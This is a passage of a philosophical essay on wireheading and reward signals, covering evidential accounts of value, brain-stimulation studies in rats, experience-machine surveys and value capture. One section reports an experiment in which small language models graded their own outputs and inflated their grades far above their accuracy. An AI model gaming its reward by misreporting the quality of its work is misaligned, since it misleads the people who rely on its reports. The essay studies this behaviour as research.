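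Their example is a plate of escamoles. A man tries them, enjoys the taste and concludes that they are good. He then learns that they are ant larvae, feels disgusted, and lowers his estimate of how good they are. Next he learns that they are very healthy. This produces no reward signal, but he already believes that he values health, so he raises his estimate again. Finally, he reflects that he has a built-in aversion to putting insects in his mouth. He would expect to feel disgust whatever his values were, so he partly reverses the downgrade. Lorell compares this to seeing a wet pavement and then noticing that the sprinklers are on, which makes it less likely that it rained. The aversion plays the same role as the wire in the Bayesian example.

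One critic replied that somebody who tries a thing and is disappointed has learned about the thing, not about himself. This fits the first mouthful of escamoles quite well. It fits another example, from *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, less well. Someone thinks he values power even at some cost to others, but when he has a chance to get it by stepping on people, he feels much more squeamish than he expected. He may have known perfectly well what stepping on people involves, but not how much he would mind it.

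The evidential view can also explain why people reject some of their own pleasures. A commenter on *reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values* imagines a sadist who feels good whenever he hurts somebody but doesn't want to hurt people and avoids it. If reward constitutes value, he is giving up something he values for the sake of something else. An evidentialist can add that the sadist may regard the pleasure as bad evidence, and so give it little or no weight when he decides what to do.

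All of this requires an agent that represents its values. Wentworth and Lorell distinguish learning, in which behaviour adapts, from learning about something, in which an agent updates a representation of it. The mouse in the table might be doing only the former. *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (Fox and Loewenstein, 2025) describes a long debate over whether even brains explicitly represent the values of actions. Some critics prefer models that adjust behaviour directly. Fox and Loewenstein reply that those models are not really free of value either, although they choose actions without explicitly representing it. This reply helps the evidentialist only a little, because an agent can use a number in learning without treating it as a belief about what matters.

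In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz thinks that looking only at rewards and estimates leaves out part of what a person values. Her example is Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and became an atheist. Masha no longer believes that mixing meat and dairy matters, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself "should I have meat or dairy?" She might eat something different if she asked whether she wanted spicy food.

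In reinforcement learning terms, Masha's old values survive in her state space, the set of categories into which she divides situations and options. A designer can derive a robot's state space from its rewards, so its categories reflect only what the robot is for. A hedge-trimming robot will represent the height of a hedge, while a maze-walking robot may need only a floor plan. Aronowitz argues that human categories also come from personal history, culture and language. In one experiment she cites, French speakers watching videos were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when someone changed direction, a point at which French tends to use a new verb. Aronowitz counts such categories as part of a person's valuing because they steer her choices and can't be worked out from her current rewards.

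Aronowitz's argument identifies a gap in any account based only on signals, even though one could reply that Masha has only a leftover habit. In another of Aronowitz's examples, Hamza wants to buy windows that are safe for birds but sorts them into single-glazed and double-glazed, when the visible coating matters far more. Suppose coated windows deserve a score of 8 and uncoated ones a 2, and half of the double-glazed windows are coated. Even with perfectly accurate feedback, he would learn that double glazing scores 5 on average and miss the difference he cares about.

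An evidentialist would tell Hamza to improve his estimates by changing his categories. Aronowitz instead thinks Hamza is ambivalent about birds and could become consistent either by changing his categories or by caring less about birds.

### When the signal is biased

De Font-Reaulx formalizes his view by adding a hidden parameter, θ, which determines how much basic value each outcome has. The agent never observes θ directly. It uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about θ from observations, including reward signals. If its model of how signals relate to θ is sound and the evidence isn't systematically misleading, its estimates approach the true values.

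Temporal-difference learning can reach the same result without any Bayesian reasoning. The signal only has to be right on average at each step, provided that the agent keeps a separate entry for every state and some standard technical conditions hold. If an apple is worth 2 and produces signals of 1 and 3 equally often, the errors cancel over time. The poster paul dfr describes ordinary temporal-difference learning as the special case in which the signal is perfectly accurate and the agent knows it.

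A biased signal is different. His example is a person whose basic value is healthy eating but whose signal responds to sugar. To use invented numbers, suppose that cake is worth −1 and produces a signal of 3, while lentils are worth 2 and produce a signal of 1. Her estimates will approach 3 for cake and 1 for lentils, and more experience will only make her preference for cake firmer. Sugar affects her much as the hidden wire affected the Bayesian agent, except that her bias has been present since birth.

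On the evidential view, a super-stimulus might be something that produces the signal without the value it usually indicates. Where most sweet things are ripe fruit, sweetness may be a good guide to food on average, and a person who relies on it will eat fairly well. If a company starts selling very sweet drinks, she gets the same signal from something that isn't good food. She has then lost something by her own standard, even if she enjoys every sip, because she was using sweetness to find good food.

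To correct the bias, she needs another source of information. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who wants a doughnut, reads that it has 600 calories and then wants it less. The label can change her estimate only if she already believes that so many calories are bad for something she values. She may have learned that from feeling ill after eating too much, or from her doctor. Neither source depends on how the doughnut tastes, so both are examples of the decoupled feedback that Everitt and colleagues describe. If all her information about food had the same bias, she would only repeat the mistake when she reflected on it.

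*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, a post about agents whose reward depends on facts they can't perceive, gives a more extreme result. The problem is in general unlearnable, even if one rules out traps, because two worlds could give an agent exactly the same observations and differ only in what is valuable there. The agent could never learn from experience which world it was in. An evidentialist agent therefore has to start with an assumption about how its signals relate to value. What would make that assumption correct in an animal is a further question about what determines a signal's content.

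Doubt about the signal can still be useful. De Font-Reaulx suggests, in the same comment posted as paul dfr, that an agent unsure of its reward signal would hesitate before doing anything irreversible. Suppose the Bayesian agent, with its belief at 0.5, can take a step that gains 10 if a state is valuable and loses 10 if it isn't. Acting now has an expected gain of 0. If the agent waits for one honest signal, half the time the signal will come and raise its belief to 0.9, which gives the step an expected gain of 8. The rest of the time it can decline, so waiting has an expected gain of 4. An agent for which the signal is the goal may also wait to find out how much reward an action brings, but it never has to consider whether the reward it got was genuine.

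### What could the signal be wrong about?

A signal can be biased only relative to something. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell accept that nothing in the outside world need correspond to a person's values. They imagine a television showing a computer-generated video of an unfamiliar object called a squirgle. No real squirgle exists, but viewers can still notice a scratch on it and predict that the scratch will be there later. The squirgle is "a thing" to the extent that treating the pictures as views of one object makes them easier to predict and describe compactly. Wentworth and Lorell argue that values are a thing in the same way, with the brain's reward signals playing the role of the screen.

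Wentworth and Lorell use the analogy to separate several kinds of change. The squirgle itself may turn into a different one, just as a person's values may change with age or pregnancy. If a viewer notices a patch that was there all along, only his beliefs have changed. If half the screen goes blue, he will conclude that the television is faulty. They treat a drug rush like the blue screen, as a sign that something is interfering with the signals.

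Critics asked what makes the blue half an error when there is no squirgle to compare it with. One could equally say that the video includes a blue square. In the same way, someone who loves singing but finds it meaningless while ill could say that the illness is distorting her signals, or that what she values is singing while healthy. Both descriptions fit everything she has felt. One possible reply is that hidden quantities often remain slightly uncertain even when we have all the data. On the usual statistical model, somebody who knew the speed of every particle in a gas would still be a little unsure of its temperature. But a gas has so many particles that almost any reasonable starting assumption leads to nearly the same temperature, whereas whether a drug rush counts as an error seems to depend almost entirely on the starting assumption.

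Compactness may not answer the question either, because "She values singing, and the drug corrupts her signals" is about as short as "she values singing and the drug". We prefer the first kind of description for the television because we know from outside the video that televisions break and what they are for. A commenter on the same post points out that some people say they like a drug and think it's awesome, while others say it hacks their reward system. He attributes the difference to whether the thought of themselves pursuing the drug seems good or bad to them.

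The compactness test does better with another commenter's example, a rat that dislikes salt until it is deprived of salt, then likes it. It is simpler to say that the rat always valued a stable balance in its body and that the signal varied with its needs than to say that its values changed. Wentworth and Lorell reply that we should accept the simpler description if it accounts better for the rewards. They also admit that a person's reward signals might not fit any consistent set of values, in which case the sceptic would be right. *AI Alignment and Human Reward* gives one reason to take this possibility seriously, which is that people use several systems for learning values. If those systems have different reward functions, no person has a single reward function.

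De Font-Reaulx answers the worry about the empty screen differently, by denying that evidentialism requires an objective property of goodness. He takes basic value to be a functional quantity, a number that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. His example is Kurt, who optimises for holiness. We can fully explain Kurt's psychology even if nothing in the world is holy.

This explains why Kurt would refuse the wire. He thinks holiness is distinct from the glow he feels in chapel, so he would not expect a wire that produced the glow to make him holier. But it doesn't show that he is right to refuse. If nothing is holy, a man who takes the glow as a sign of holiness is equally mistaken whether it comes from the wire or from chapel. The convergence results don't help, because they concern estimates that approach the values set by the true θ. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether anything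 in the world makes value representations accurate. But he also says that a manufactured signal misleads, and it can mislead only if there is something to be wrong about.

Kurt can be wrong in a weaker sense. Suppose he venerates a bone because he thinks it belonged to a saint, and then learns that it came from a pig. He was wrong by his own rules for deciding what is holy, whether or not anything is holy. The man who deleted his game can say something similar about his craving, which pointed towards another hour of play when everything else he knew about his life pointed towards his daughter. So a proxy can betray a value by the agent's own standard. This is a weaker kind of error than a mistake about distance, because it depends on the rules each person applies to the evidence. Two people with the same signals and different rules could reach opposite verdicts on the same drug, and there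 might be no fact that would show either to be wrong.

The generator in a GAN has no such rules, because nothing in its training requires it to treat the discriminator's output as evidence about anything else. So evidentialism gives us no reason to say that the generator loses something when it fools the discriminator. We could imagine a different generator that kept its own estimate of how good its pictures were and treated each score as evidence of their quality. If it learned that the discriminator had stopped training and had never seen a certain kind of picture, it could discount a score of 0.95 for a picture of that kind, as the Bayesian agent discounts the wire.

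## Does an agent that pursues the signal itself lose anything?

Evidentialism explains why someone would refuse a wire that triggers her reward signal, as long as she wants something other than the signal. But Tyre imagines a man who wants the signal itself. He is after upticks of pleasure, and everything else in his life is a means of getting them.

### The good life as a ferry

Suppose a woman can visit her sister only by taking a ferry across a river. If the council builds a bridge, she loses nothing, because she never wanted the ferry ride for its own sake. On the target view, the man is in the same position. His brain supplies pleasure only if he leads a flourishing life, which takes decades of effort and may not work out. If a wire supplied the pleasure directly, he would have everything he wanted with much less effort and risk.

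A defender of this view can answer the obvious complaints. If the woman misses riding the ferry, she valued the crossing too, and the target view counts it among her aims. If the man says he would miss his friends, the defender can ask whether he would still miss them with the wire switched on. If he wouldn't, his friends were a means, like the ferry. If he would, he wants more than pleasure, and Tyre's description doesn't fit him.

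Some philosophers apply the argument much more widely. Hedonists about well-being hold that only pleasure and pain make a person's life good or bad for her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains that they can agree that a Nobel Prize improves the winner's life, but only through effects such as the pleasure it causes. Silverstein, who defends hedonism, argues that pleasure determines how all our desires form, so even a person who turns down a pleasant illusion acts on a preference that pleasure produced. The encyclopedia objects that this relies on unconscious desires that nobody has shown to exist. Also, even if pleasure shapes all our desires, we could still desire things other than pleasure. A girl may take up chess because she enjoys her grandfather's praise, and still care about chess after he has died.

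So the argument works only if pleasure is all the man wants and the wire would give it to him. The most famous evidence about such wires comes from rats.

### Rats at the lever

James Olds and Peter Milner, working at McGill University in Montreal, first planned to explore a part of the brain that controls sleep, as Olds recalls in a passage reproduced in HedWeb's *James Olds*. Researchers at Yale had just found a place in the brain where electrical stimulation made animals avoid whatever had triggered it. Olds and Milner wanted to know whether there were also places where an animal would seek the stimulation.

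*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reports an experiment in which each rat had an electrode in its brain and a lever that delivered a brief pulse of current. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, kept pressing the lever for the pulse alone, at rates comparable to those natural rewards produce. Olds and Milner also counted presses with the current switched off, since a rat may press a lever for no particular reason. *health olds milner 1954*, a set of unsigned student notes, says the stimulation was rewarding in 7 of the 15 rats, so the effect depended on where the electrode was.

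The comparison with an unpowered lever matters because rats can press one fairly often. In one later set-up, rats stepped on an unpowered pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay in front of the only opening in the box, and then about five times an hour or less. With the current on, they pressed it at least 200 times in the first hour. Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, a textbook caption, reports that some of Olds's rats pressed up to 5,000 times an hour and that some pressed for 24 hours without rest.

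Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, credits the two men with having "brought pleasure into the brain". The title of their paper mentions only positive reinforcement, meaning that the pulse made the animals press more often. But Olds himself titled a 1956 article "Pleasure centers in the brain". Inferring pleasure from reinforcement requires assuming that animals work hardest for what they most enjoy.

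The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has given reasons to doubt this. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) summarises his distinction between liking, which is close to finding something tasty, and wanting, which is close to appetite or craving. They depend on distinct brain processes, and some interventions suppress one without affecting the other. An animal whose liking alone is suppressed should keep working for something it now enjoys less.

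An animal can also start to want something more before it has enjoyed it. Rats deprived of salt come to like it, but in an experiment Sotala cites, they started wanting it before they had tasted any in their deprived state, so they could not have been responding to pleasure they had already had from it.

A wire that increased only wanting might therefore produce the same frantic pressing with little or no enjoyment. We can't tell from Olds and Milner's counts whether that happened, because a rat would press whether it enjoyed the pulse or only craved it.

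This divides the target view. Someone who goes strictly by behaviour can say that the rat values the pulse and gets it 5,000 times an hour, whatever the rat feels. That position is consistent, but it doesn't show that Tyre's man would be better off, as he expected to be. If his wire acted on wanting alone, he would spend his days pressing a button without enjoying it or being able to stop, and a hedonist would say he was much worse off.

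Behaviour can even suggest the opposite of what the agent wants. Sotala describes a test in which a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get two, though they understand the rule. An observer who inferred their values from their pointing would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

Sotala suggests, as a preliminary conjecture, that the values that matter most to us involve liking, and that wants without liking are closer to compulsions. But a patient may want to know whether her illness is fatal, and value knowing, even if she expects to hate the answer. Enjoyment is a better guide to people's values than how often they press a lever, but it misses some of them.

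### A model that marks its own work

Engineers can build a similar lever for a language model by letting it set its own reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) reports an experiment in which two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, learned to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in a sentence. Training lasted 500 rounds and strengthened whatever behaviour earned more reward than usual.

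The training had three versions. In the control version, the reward was an external score for the answer. In the "honest" version, the model also graded its answer from 0 to 1, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the self-grading version, the reward was the model's grade.

Africa and Ting prove that an ideal reward-maximiser in the self-grading version should always award itself full marks. Suppose honest work earns at most 0.2 a round on average. A grade of 1 earns at least 0.8 more, and it doesn't reduce later rewards because the same grade will be available next time. The models' behaviour came close to this on the hardest task to mark. When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control version. Its grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92, compared with about 0.55 in the honest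 version, so much of the gap was ordinary overconfidence.

The inflation was smaller where answers were clearly right or wrong, at about 0.20 for film reviews. Mistral still got about three quarters of its sums right while inflating its marks. The models were small and the tasks simple, and a more capable model might not inflate its marks, or might do so less visibly.

The experiment shows which behaviour the training strengthens. It provides little evidence about whether the model lost anything, because nothing in the self-grading version rewarded a good summary, and there is no evidence that either model cared about good summaries by some standard of its own. The people who wanted good summaries did lose something. To claim the same for the model, we would need evidence that accuracy mattered to it apart from the reward, such as an attempt to check its summaries when no grade depended on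 them. The high grades also don't show that the model enjoyed receiving them.

### Would people take the machine?

Researchers can ask people more directly whether they want only pleasure. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give someone any experiences she liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She would believe it was all real. Someone who wants only pleasure should choose to use the machine.

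Most people say they wouldn't enter the experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013), 66 of 79 students (84%) chose reality. Carrier, who writes about philosophy on his own site, reports that 76% of professional philosophers surveyed would not enter the machine and 13% would. He says he would enter if it didn't deceive him about what was going on, and he suspects that most of those who refused assumed it would.

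Felipe De Brigard tested the reverse case, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education. He asked students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in an experience machine, and then asked whether they wanted to leave. When they were told nothing about their life outside, 54% chose to leave. The figure was 13% if they would wake up in a maximum-security prison and 50% if they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. Status quo bias is psychologists' term for an irrational preference for keeping things as they are.

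*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) reports that each group had only 24 students. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only the 13% figure. This makes the reversal look larger than it was, because hardly anyone wants to go to prison. Comparing Weijers's 84% with De Brigard's 54% is fairer, though those figures come from different students who read different stories. The Monaco result is harder to explain if people care only about pleasure or only about reality, since the artist's life offered plenty of both.

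*Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) presents a gentler reversal. You learn at a conference that your life has been simulated, and you take a pill that wakes you up. Reality is much like the life you knew, only duller. Most of your friends are in machines or never existed, and your father is not the man you know as Dad. Weijers says that far more people choose the machine in this story than in Nozick's, though he bases this on his experience of presenting it, not on a survey.

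To separate the possible causes, Weijers tested a series of scenarios. One was a cleaner version of Nozick's, in which the reader has already tried the machine. Another was about a stranger called Boris. In the last, Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. The two middle figures below come from the differences Weijers reports between scenarios.

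| Scenario | Chose the machine |
|---|---|
| Nozick's original | 16% |
| Cleaner version, choosing for oneself | about 32% |
| Choosing for a stranger | about 44% |
| Stranger who has spent half his life in a machine | about 55% |

The share rose by about 40 percentage points in all, but removing the status quo directly accounted for only about 12 of them. Choosing for a stranger may also reduce people's attachment to the present, which could account for up to 12 more. The largest increase came from clarifying the story. In the original version, about a third of those who refused gave reasons that Nozick had ruled out, such as a worry that the machine would break down.

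### What the bias leaves standing

Even in the last scenario, about 45% chose a real life for Boris, although the machine had been vastly more enjoyable. If they understood the question and cared only about how his life felt, they should have chosen the machine. The other 55% need not be hedonists. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that a person can value reality and still think that enough extra pleasure outweighs it. This fits De Brigard's results, in which far more people preferred the machine to prison than preferred it to Monaco.

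Rowland tested the idea by making Boris's two possible lives equally happy. Of 81 people, 73 chose the real life over the one in the machine. The explanations from seven of the other eight showed that they had ticked the wrong box or expected the machine to be safer or more pleasant.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discounts this result because the survey offered no way to say that the lives were equally good. It also raises what it calls the freebie problem, which is that anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters should choose it when they lose nothing by doing so. Rowland answers the first objection by pointing out that people also explained their choices. Only one of the 73 said that it made no difference, while most said something about reality mattering in itself. That is a good answer, but because of the freebie problem, the survey still shows only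 that many people give reality some weight, not how much. The problem doesn't apply to the 45% who picked reality for Boris, because that choice meant giving up pleasure.

Some of people's apparent attachment to reality may be attachment to particular people. In Weijers's 2018 experiments, 42% of 140 respondents said they should accept a permanent place in a machine. Among another 101 people, who read that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, 68% said they should accept. A hedonist can also explain the increase, since life without family or friends is less pleasant. The other 32% are harder for a hedonist to explain, because the machine offered them enhanced versions of everyone they had lost.

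*There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019) describes an objection from Basil Smith, who thinks it may be perfectly rational to hold on to valuable things such as relationships and a familiar place, in which case "bias" is the wrong word. Weijers lists reality, pleasure and having certain things stay the same among the factors that seem important in all the studies. De Brigard still stresses the biases, and *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025) adds that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning there. But Second Life users meet other people, while each of Weijers's machines serves one person.

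Nozick's machine also differs from the wire because it provides a whole simulated life rather than only a signal. The encyclopedia describes two other studies that used cases closer to the wire. Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that makes someone feel wonderful without changing what she perceives, and the share in favour rose from 29% to 53%. Inglis asked students at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is plugged into a machine that gives pure pleasure and no other experiences. Only 5.3% thought this future was good and that we should desire it. The two questions differ in too many ways for us to tell why the answers differ, but one likely reason is that a person who takes the pill keeps her job and friends and still perceives the world around her.

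Philosophers usually want the surveys to show that reality is good for everyone, which is a much stronger claim than that most people choose it. The ferry argument requires much less. It works only for someone who wants only pleasure, and the surveys suggest that few people do. The surveys give no reason to think that those few would lose anything to the wire.

### When the number becomes the point

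A person can also start out wanting more than the signal and end up wanting only the signal, which Nguyen calls value capture. The signal is a simplified version of her values that comes from her social setting, usually as a number such as a step count, a tally of likes on Twitter or a citation rate.

Suppose the woman who drummed her fingers to save her streak has worn her watch for two years and no longer thinks much about fitness. She has stopped swimming because the watch doesn't count it, and stopped walking with an old friend who goes too slowly. Her count has never been higher, and she now cares about it for its own sake.

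She has lost nothing by her new standard, but she has lost swimming, some of her health and perhaps a friend by the standard she had when she bought the watch. Her values have changed to match the measure, whereas in an ordinary case of Goodhart's law they would have stayed the same.

Nguyen has another objection, which doesn't depend on how much she swims. A person who cares about health has to keep working out what she should do for it. If her knee hurts, she can decide to rest this month. Once she cares about the count, someone else has already made that decision, and the target stays at ten thousand whether or not her knee hurts. She has let someone else run part of her life, perhaps a company that picked the figure because it was easy to remember.

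Whether the agent has lost anything on balance depends on whether the change should be judged by her old standard or her new one. If the old standard always applied, people who took up running to lose weight and came to love it would be making a mistake by carrying on after reaching their target, and nobody thinks they are. But always applying the new standard would justify every case in which a proxy successfully replaces the original value, even when the cause is a drug that makes people want only more of it.

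### Would she stand by it?

One answer is to defer to whichever standard the person would endorse on reflection. Sotala mentions the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. The craving is his own, and he may give in to it every day, but he doesn't endorse it. The runner presumably does endorse her love of running. This also explains why the man who deleted his game had a complaint, while the man who fondly remembered his winter of play didn't.

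If a defender of the target view counts reflective wishes among the things an agent optimises for, he has to explain why those wishes should outrank a much stronger craving. He started with strength as his only measure.

Someone who reflects on a proxy may endorse it because pursuing it has shaped her judgment. A scholar who has counted her citations for twenty years might defend the practice by arguing that research nobody cites helps nobody. She is partly right. But when she considers a possible exception, such as a slow and careful book that three people might read, she relies on a sense of importance trained by those years of counting. She might therefore endorse the metric sincerely even though pursuing it has harmed her.

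The reversed experience machine suggests that the problem is common. Whether people prefer reality seems to depend partly on whether they start out in it. Somebody inside the machine might think hard about her life and approve of it, but her approval would reflect her starting point as well as her values.

Weijers borrows the reversal test from Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. One imagines that the other option is the status quo and sees whether the preference survives. The woman doesn't want to stop caring about the count on her watch. But suppose she had never owned a watch, swam twice a week and walked with her friend on Sundays. Would she give those up to start caring about a number? If not, her attachment to the count may come mainly from already having it.

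The test removes the advantage of whatever she has now, but not the watch's effect on her judgement, because she has already worn it for two years when she imagines the other life. She could get better evidence by putting the watch in a drawer for a few months and then asking again. If she reaches the same verdict with and without the watch, she has a good reason to trust that verdict, though not proof, since old habits can last longer than a few months. If she approves of the count whenever she wears the watch and of swimming whenever she doesn't, she could say that she has lost something by one of her standards, but there may be no further fact about which standard is right.

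## Can a value be held jointly by an agent and its surroundings?

The woman with the step-counting watch may find that she cares about swimming again when she puts the watch in a drawer. Her surroundings clearly affect what she values, and on the joint view they can also hold part of the value. Tyre cited no text when he called this view Aristotelian, but two of Aristotle's arguments are relevant to it.

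### What Aristotle offers

Aristotle begins the *Nicomachean Ethics* with the idea that every art and inquiry aims at some good. Medicine aims at health, shipbuilding at a ship and strategy at victory. He holds that when an activity has a product, the product is better than the activity, and that some arts serve others, as bridle-making serves riding. A generator seems rather like a bridle-maker in this scheme. A bridle-maker whose work passes inspection but breaks the first time someone rides with it has failed at his craft, even if his bridles sell well.

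*Notes on Nicomachean Ethics I.7*, a set of university notes, lays out how chapter 7 of the first book applies this way of thinking to human life. The highest good must be final, meaning that people pursue it for its own sake, and self-sufficient, meaning that a life with it lacks nothing. Eudaimonia meets both conditions, but knowing this doesn't tell anyone how to live. Aristotle therefore asks what function (*ergon*) a human being has, just as a flute-player's function is to play the flute. He rules out growth, which plants share, and perception, which animals share, and settles on activity guided by reason. Living well means performing this activity well, as a good flute-player plays the flute well.

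A generator that turns out blank pictures is a bad generator by the standard of function, just as a blunt knife is a bad knife, but being blunt doesn't matter to the knife. Aristotle can connect function with what people care about because he also thinks that everyone wants eudaimonia, even if they disagree about what it is. Without a similar premise about generators, the function argument can't show that the generator has lost anything it valued.

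Aristotle's other argument, in the *Politics*, is that a whole is prior to its parts. If a body is destroyed, he argues, no hand or foot remains except in name, as we might call a carved stone a hand. A hand is defined by what it can do, and a severed hand can't do it. He uses the comparison to show that the state is prior to the individual, who is not self-sufficient alone.

This resembles Tyre's remark that someone who saw the generator outside its GAN might be unable to tell what system it had belonged to. After training a GAN, engineers commonly discard the discriminator and keep the generator, which still turns random numbers into faces. One could call the removed generator a generator in name only, but if ability is what counts, it is still genuine. The generator in Tyre's puzzle has the opposite problem. It is still in its GAN but has lost its ability, like a hand that is attached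 to the arm but can no longer grip.

The order of events also affects what an observer could work out. If someone had removed the generator while it was still making faces, she could run it and see the faces, but not that it had once had an opponent. If it had already overpowered its discriminator, she might see only coloured noise. Tyre is right that she would then have to know what it had been competing against.

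The priority of the whole can mean several things, as the example of a hand shows. A hand needs the body's blood to keep working. Nobody can explain what a hand is without mentioning what it does for a body. And when someone grips a rope, the arm and the brain take part in the gripping. A defender of the joint view might be making any of three corresponding claims about values.

### Dependence, individuation and constitution

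| Claim | Meaning | What follows for the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | The surroundings cause the agent to keep its value or act on it | It needs a capable discriminator to go on making good pictures, whatever it values |
| Individuation | The surroundings help fix what the value is about | Its value may be about good pictures, in which case a blank picture that passes is a failure |
| Constitution | The surroundings are part of what holds the value | The generator alone has only part of the value, and the pair has the whole |

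Tyre's phrase that half of the value is encoded in the partner suggests constitution, the most ambitious of the three. Much of the joint view's appeal may come from examples that support only dependence.

Suppose a writer sends her long articles to a demanding editor, who keeps returning them until the evidence supports every claim and a stranger could follow the argument. If dependence holds, she would be less careful without him. If individuation holds, what she aims for when she tries to write a good article depends partly on his corrections and on the tradition they both work in. If constitution holds, her caring about good articles happens partly in his office.

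### How other people keep someone careful

There is good evidence for dependence, some of it from a dispute about whether people have virtues at all. From the late 1990s, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used psychological experiments to argue that small features of a situation influence conduct more than traits such as honesty do. If they were right, Aristotelian virtue ethics would describe a kind of character that few people have. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character*, many psychologists had already left the situationist movement by the 1980s, and very few would now accept its original claims. The experiments can still show that situations influence conduct, even if they don't show that character is unimportant.

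Merritt (2000), in *Virtue Ethics and Situationist Personality Psychology*, accepts much of this challenge. She argues that a person's virtue may depend deeply on particular relationships and settings for as long as it lasts, and still be virtue. She thinks this is harder for followers of Aristotle to accept than for followers of Hume, because Aristotle wanted good conduct to come from a firm and settled character. Tyre's label is therefore a little unfair. Aristotle does treat individuals as incomplete on their own in the *Politics*, but by the standard of his *Ethics*, the writer would ideally not need her editor.

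In *Procrastination and the Extended Will*, Heath and Anderson make a similar case about self-control. By their definition, someone procrastinates when she puts off an unpleasant task even though she knows the delay will make things worse and has reason to expect she will regret it. People seldom overcome this by willpower alone. They arrange their lives to need less of it, for instance by leaving their running shoes in front of the coffee maker. Other people help even more. A deadline can work even when everybody knows there is no penalty for missing it, and some couples give each other what Heath and Anderson call a "license to nag".

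Heath and Anderson's best evidence comes from people who have lost their usual support. Students in their first years at college procrastinate far more than the general public, but their procrastination then is a poor predictor of how they will work later in life. Many have just left behind their parents, usual desk and daily routine. Heath and Anderson conclude that self-discipline belongs to a person in a context and is not simply a personality trait.

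They say in passing that tools such as a pencil and paper are often a proper part of a person's thinking. But their account of procrastination needs only the weaker claim that surroundings can help a person carry out her intentions. The student who regrets the unwritten essay wanted to write it all along, which is why the delay counts as procrastination and not as a change of mind. Anderson's web page, *Extended will, procrastination, and executive autonomy*, describes the topic as executive autonomy, the ability to carry out one's chosen intentions. The parents and the desk helped the student act on her value, and nothing in the example suggests that they held it for her.

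A defender of the target view can accept all of this. The writer may have wanted only to get published, and the editor made writing good articles the easiest way to do it. The writer's dependence on the editor shows why the good work stops when the editor weakens, but not whether good work was ever the writer's aim.

### What the writer is trying to do

The best-known defence of individuation comes from the philosophy of language. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that its rivers contain XYZ, a different substance that looks and tastes like water. A woman on Earth and her double on that planet could be alike on the inside, but her beliefs would be about water and her double's would be about XYZ. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) points out that the difference comes from each woman's history. If someone moved the first woman to the other planet overnight,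 she would look at a river of XYZ and wrongly believe that it was water.

The same kind of argument applies to goals. Two engineers could start two generators from the same random parameters, then train one on faces and the other on handwritten digits. The networks are identical at the start, so only their surroundings can make one a generator of faces. Even the target view needs the surroundings here, because one network will have to fool a discriminator trained on faces and the other a discriminator trained on digits. The two views disagree about which part of the surroundings matters. On the target view, the goal is to get a favourable verdict from the discriminator. Defenders of the joint view have to show that the goal involves the photographs, not just the verdict.

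Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) gives a reason to look past the verdict in the case of human beings. MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who doesn't much want to learn. An adult offers the child sweets for playing and more for winning. As long as the child wants only the sweets, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. But he may come to care about what chess itself offers, such as a certain kind of analytic skill and imagination, and then he would defeat himself, not the adult, by cheating.

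MacIntyre calls the sweets an external good because there are other ways to get them. The skill is a good internal to the practice of chess. Nobody can say what it is without describing chess or a similar game, and only people with experience of the game can judge it well. A beginner has to accept that existing standards are better than his own taste, although good players may later change those standards.

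The writer is in a similar position. Suppose she wants to be fair to people she disagrees with, and to write endings that follow from what came before. Neither aim makes sense apart from a practice of writing and reading arguments, and she learned what both involve partly from the editor's complaints. She can also be wrong about what her value requires. The philosopher Tyler Burge described a patient who thinks the arthritis in his joints has spread to his thigh. He means by "arthritis" whatever his doctors mean by it, so he is mistaken, because arthritis affects only joints. Similarly, a young historian may believe that good history needs a footnote for every sentence. If she wants to write good history, not just history with many footnotes, her aim commits her to a standard she doesn't yet understand.

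This works only for people who care about the practice. The child who wants only sweets loses nothing by cheating, and a writer who wants only money loses nothing by fooling her editor. The practice supplies the standard, but a writer who falls short of it fails by her own standards only if she has already adopted it.

The content of a value may also change gradually. Many philosophers who accept Putnam's argument think that a woman who spent decades on the other planet would eventually have beliefs about XYZ. Similarly, if the writer moved to a magazine with lower standards, her articles in the first month would fall short of her own aim, but after twenty years she might use "a good article" to mean whatever that magazine prints. Some cases of value capture are hard to judge because there may be no one day on which the value changed.

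### Could the editor be part of the writer's mind?

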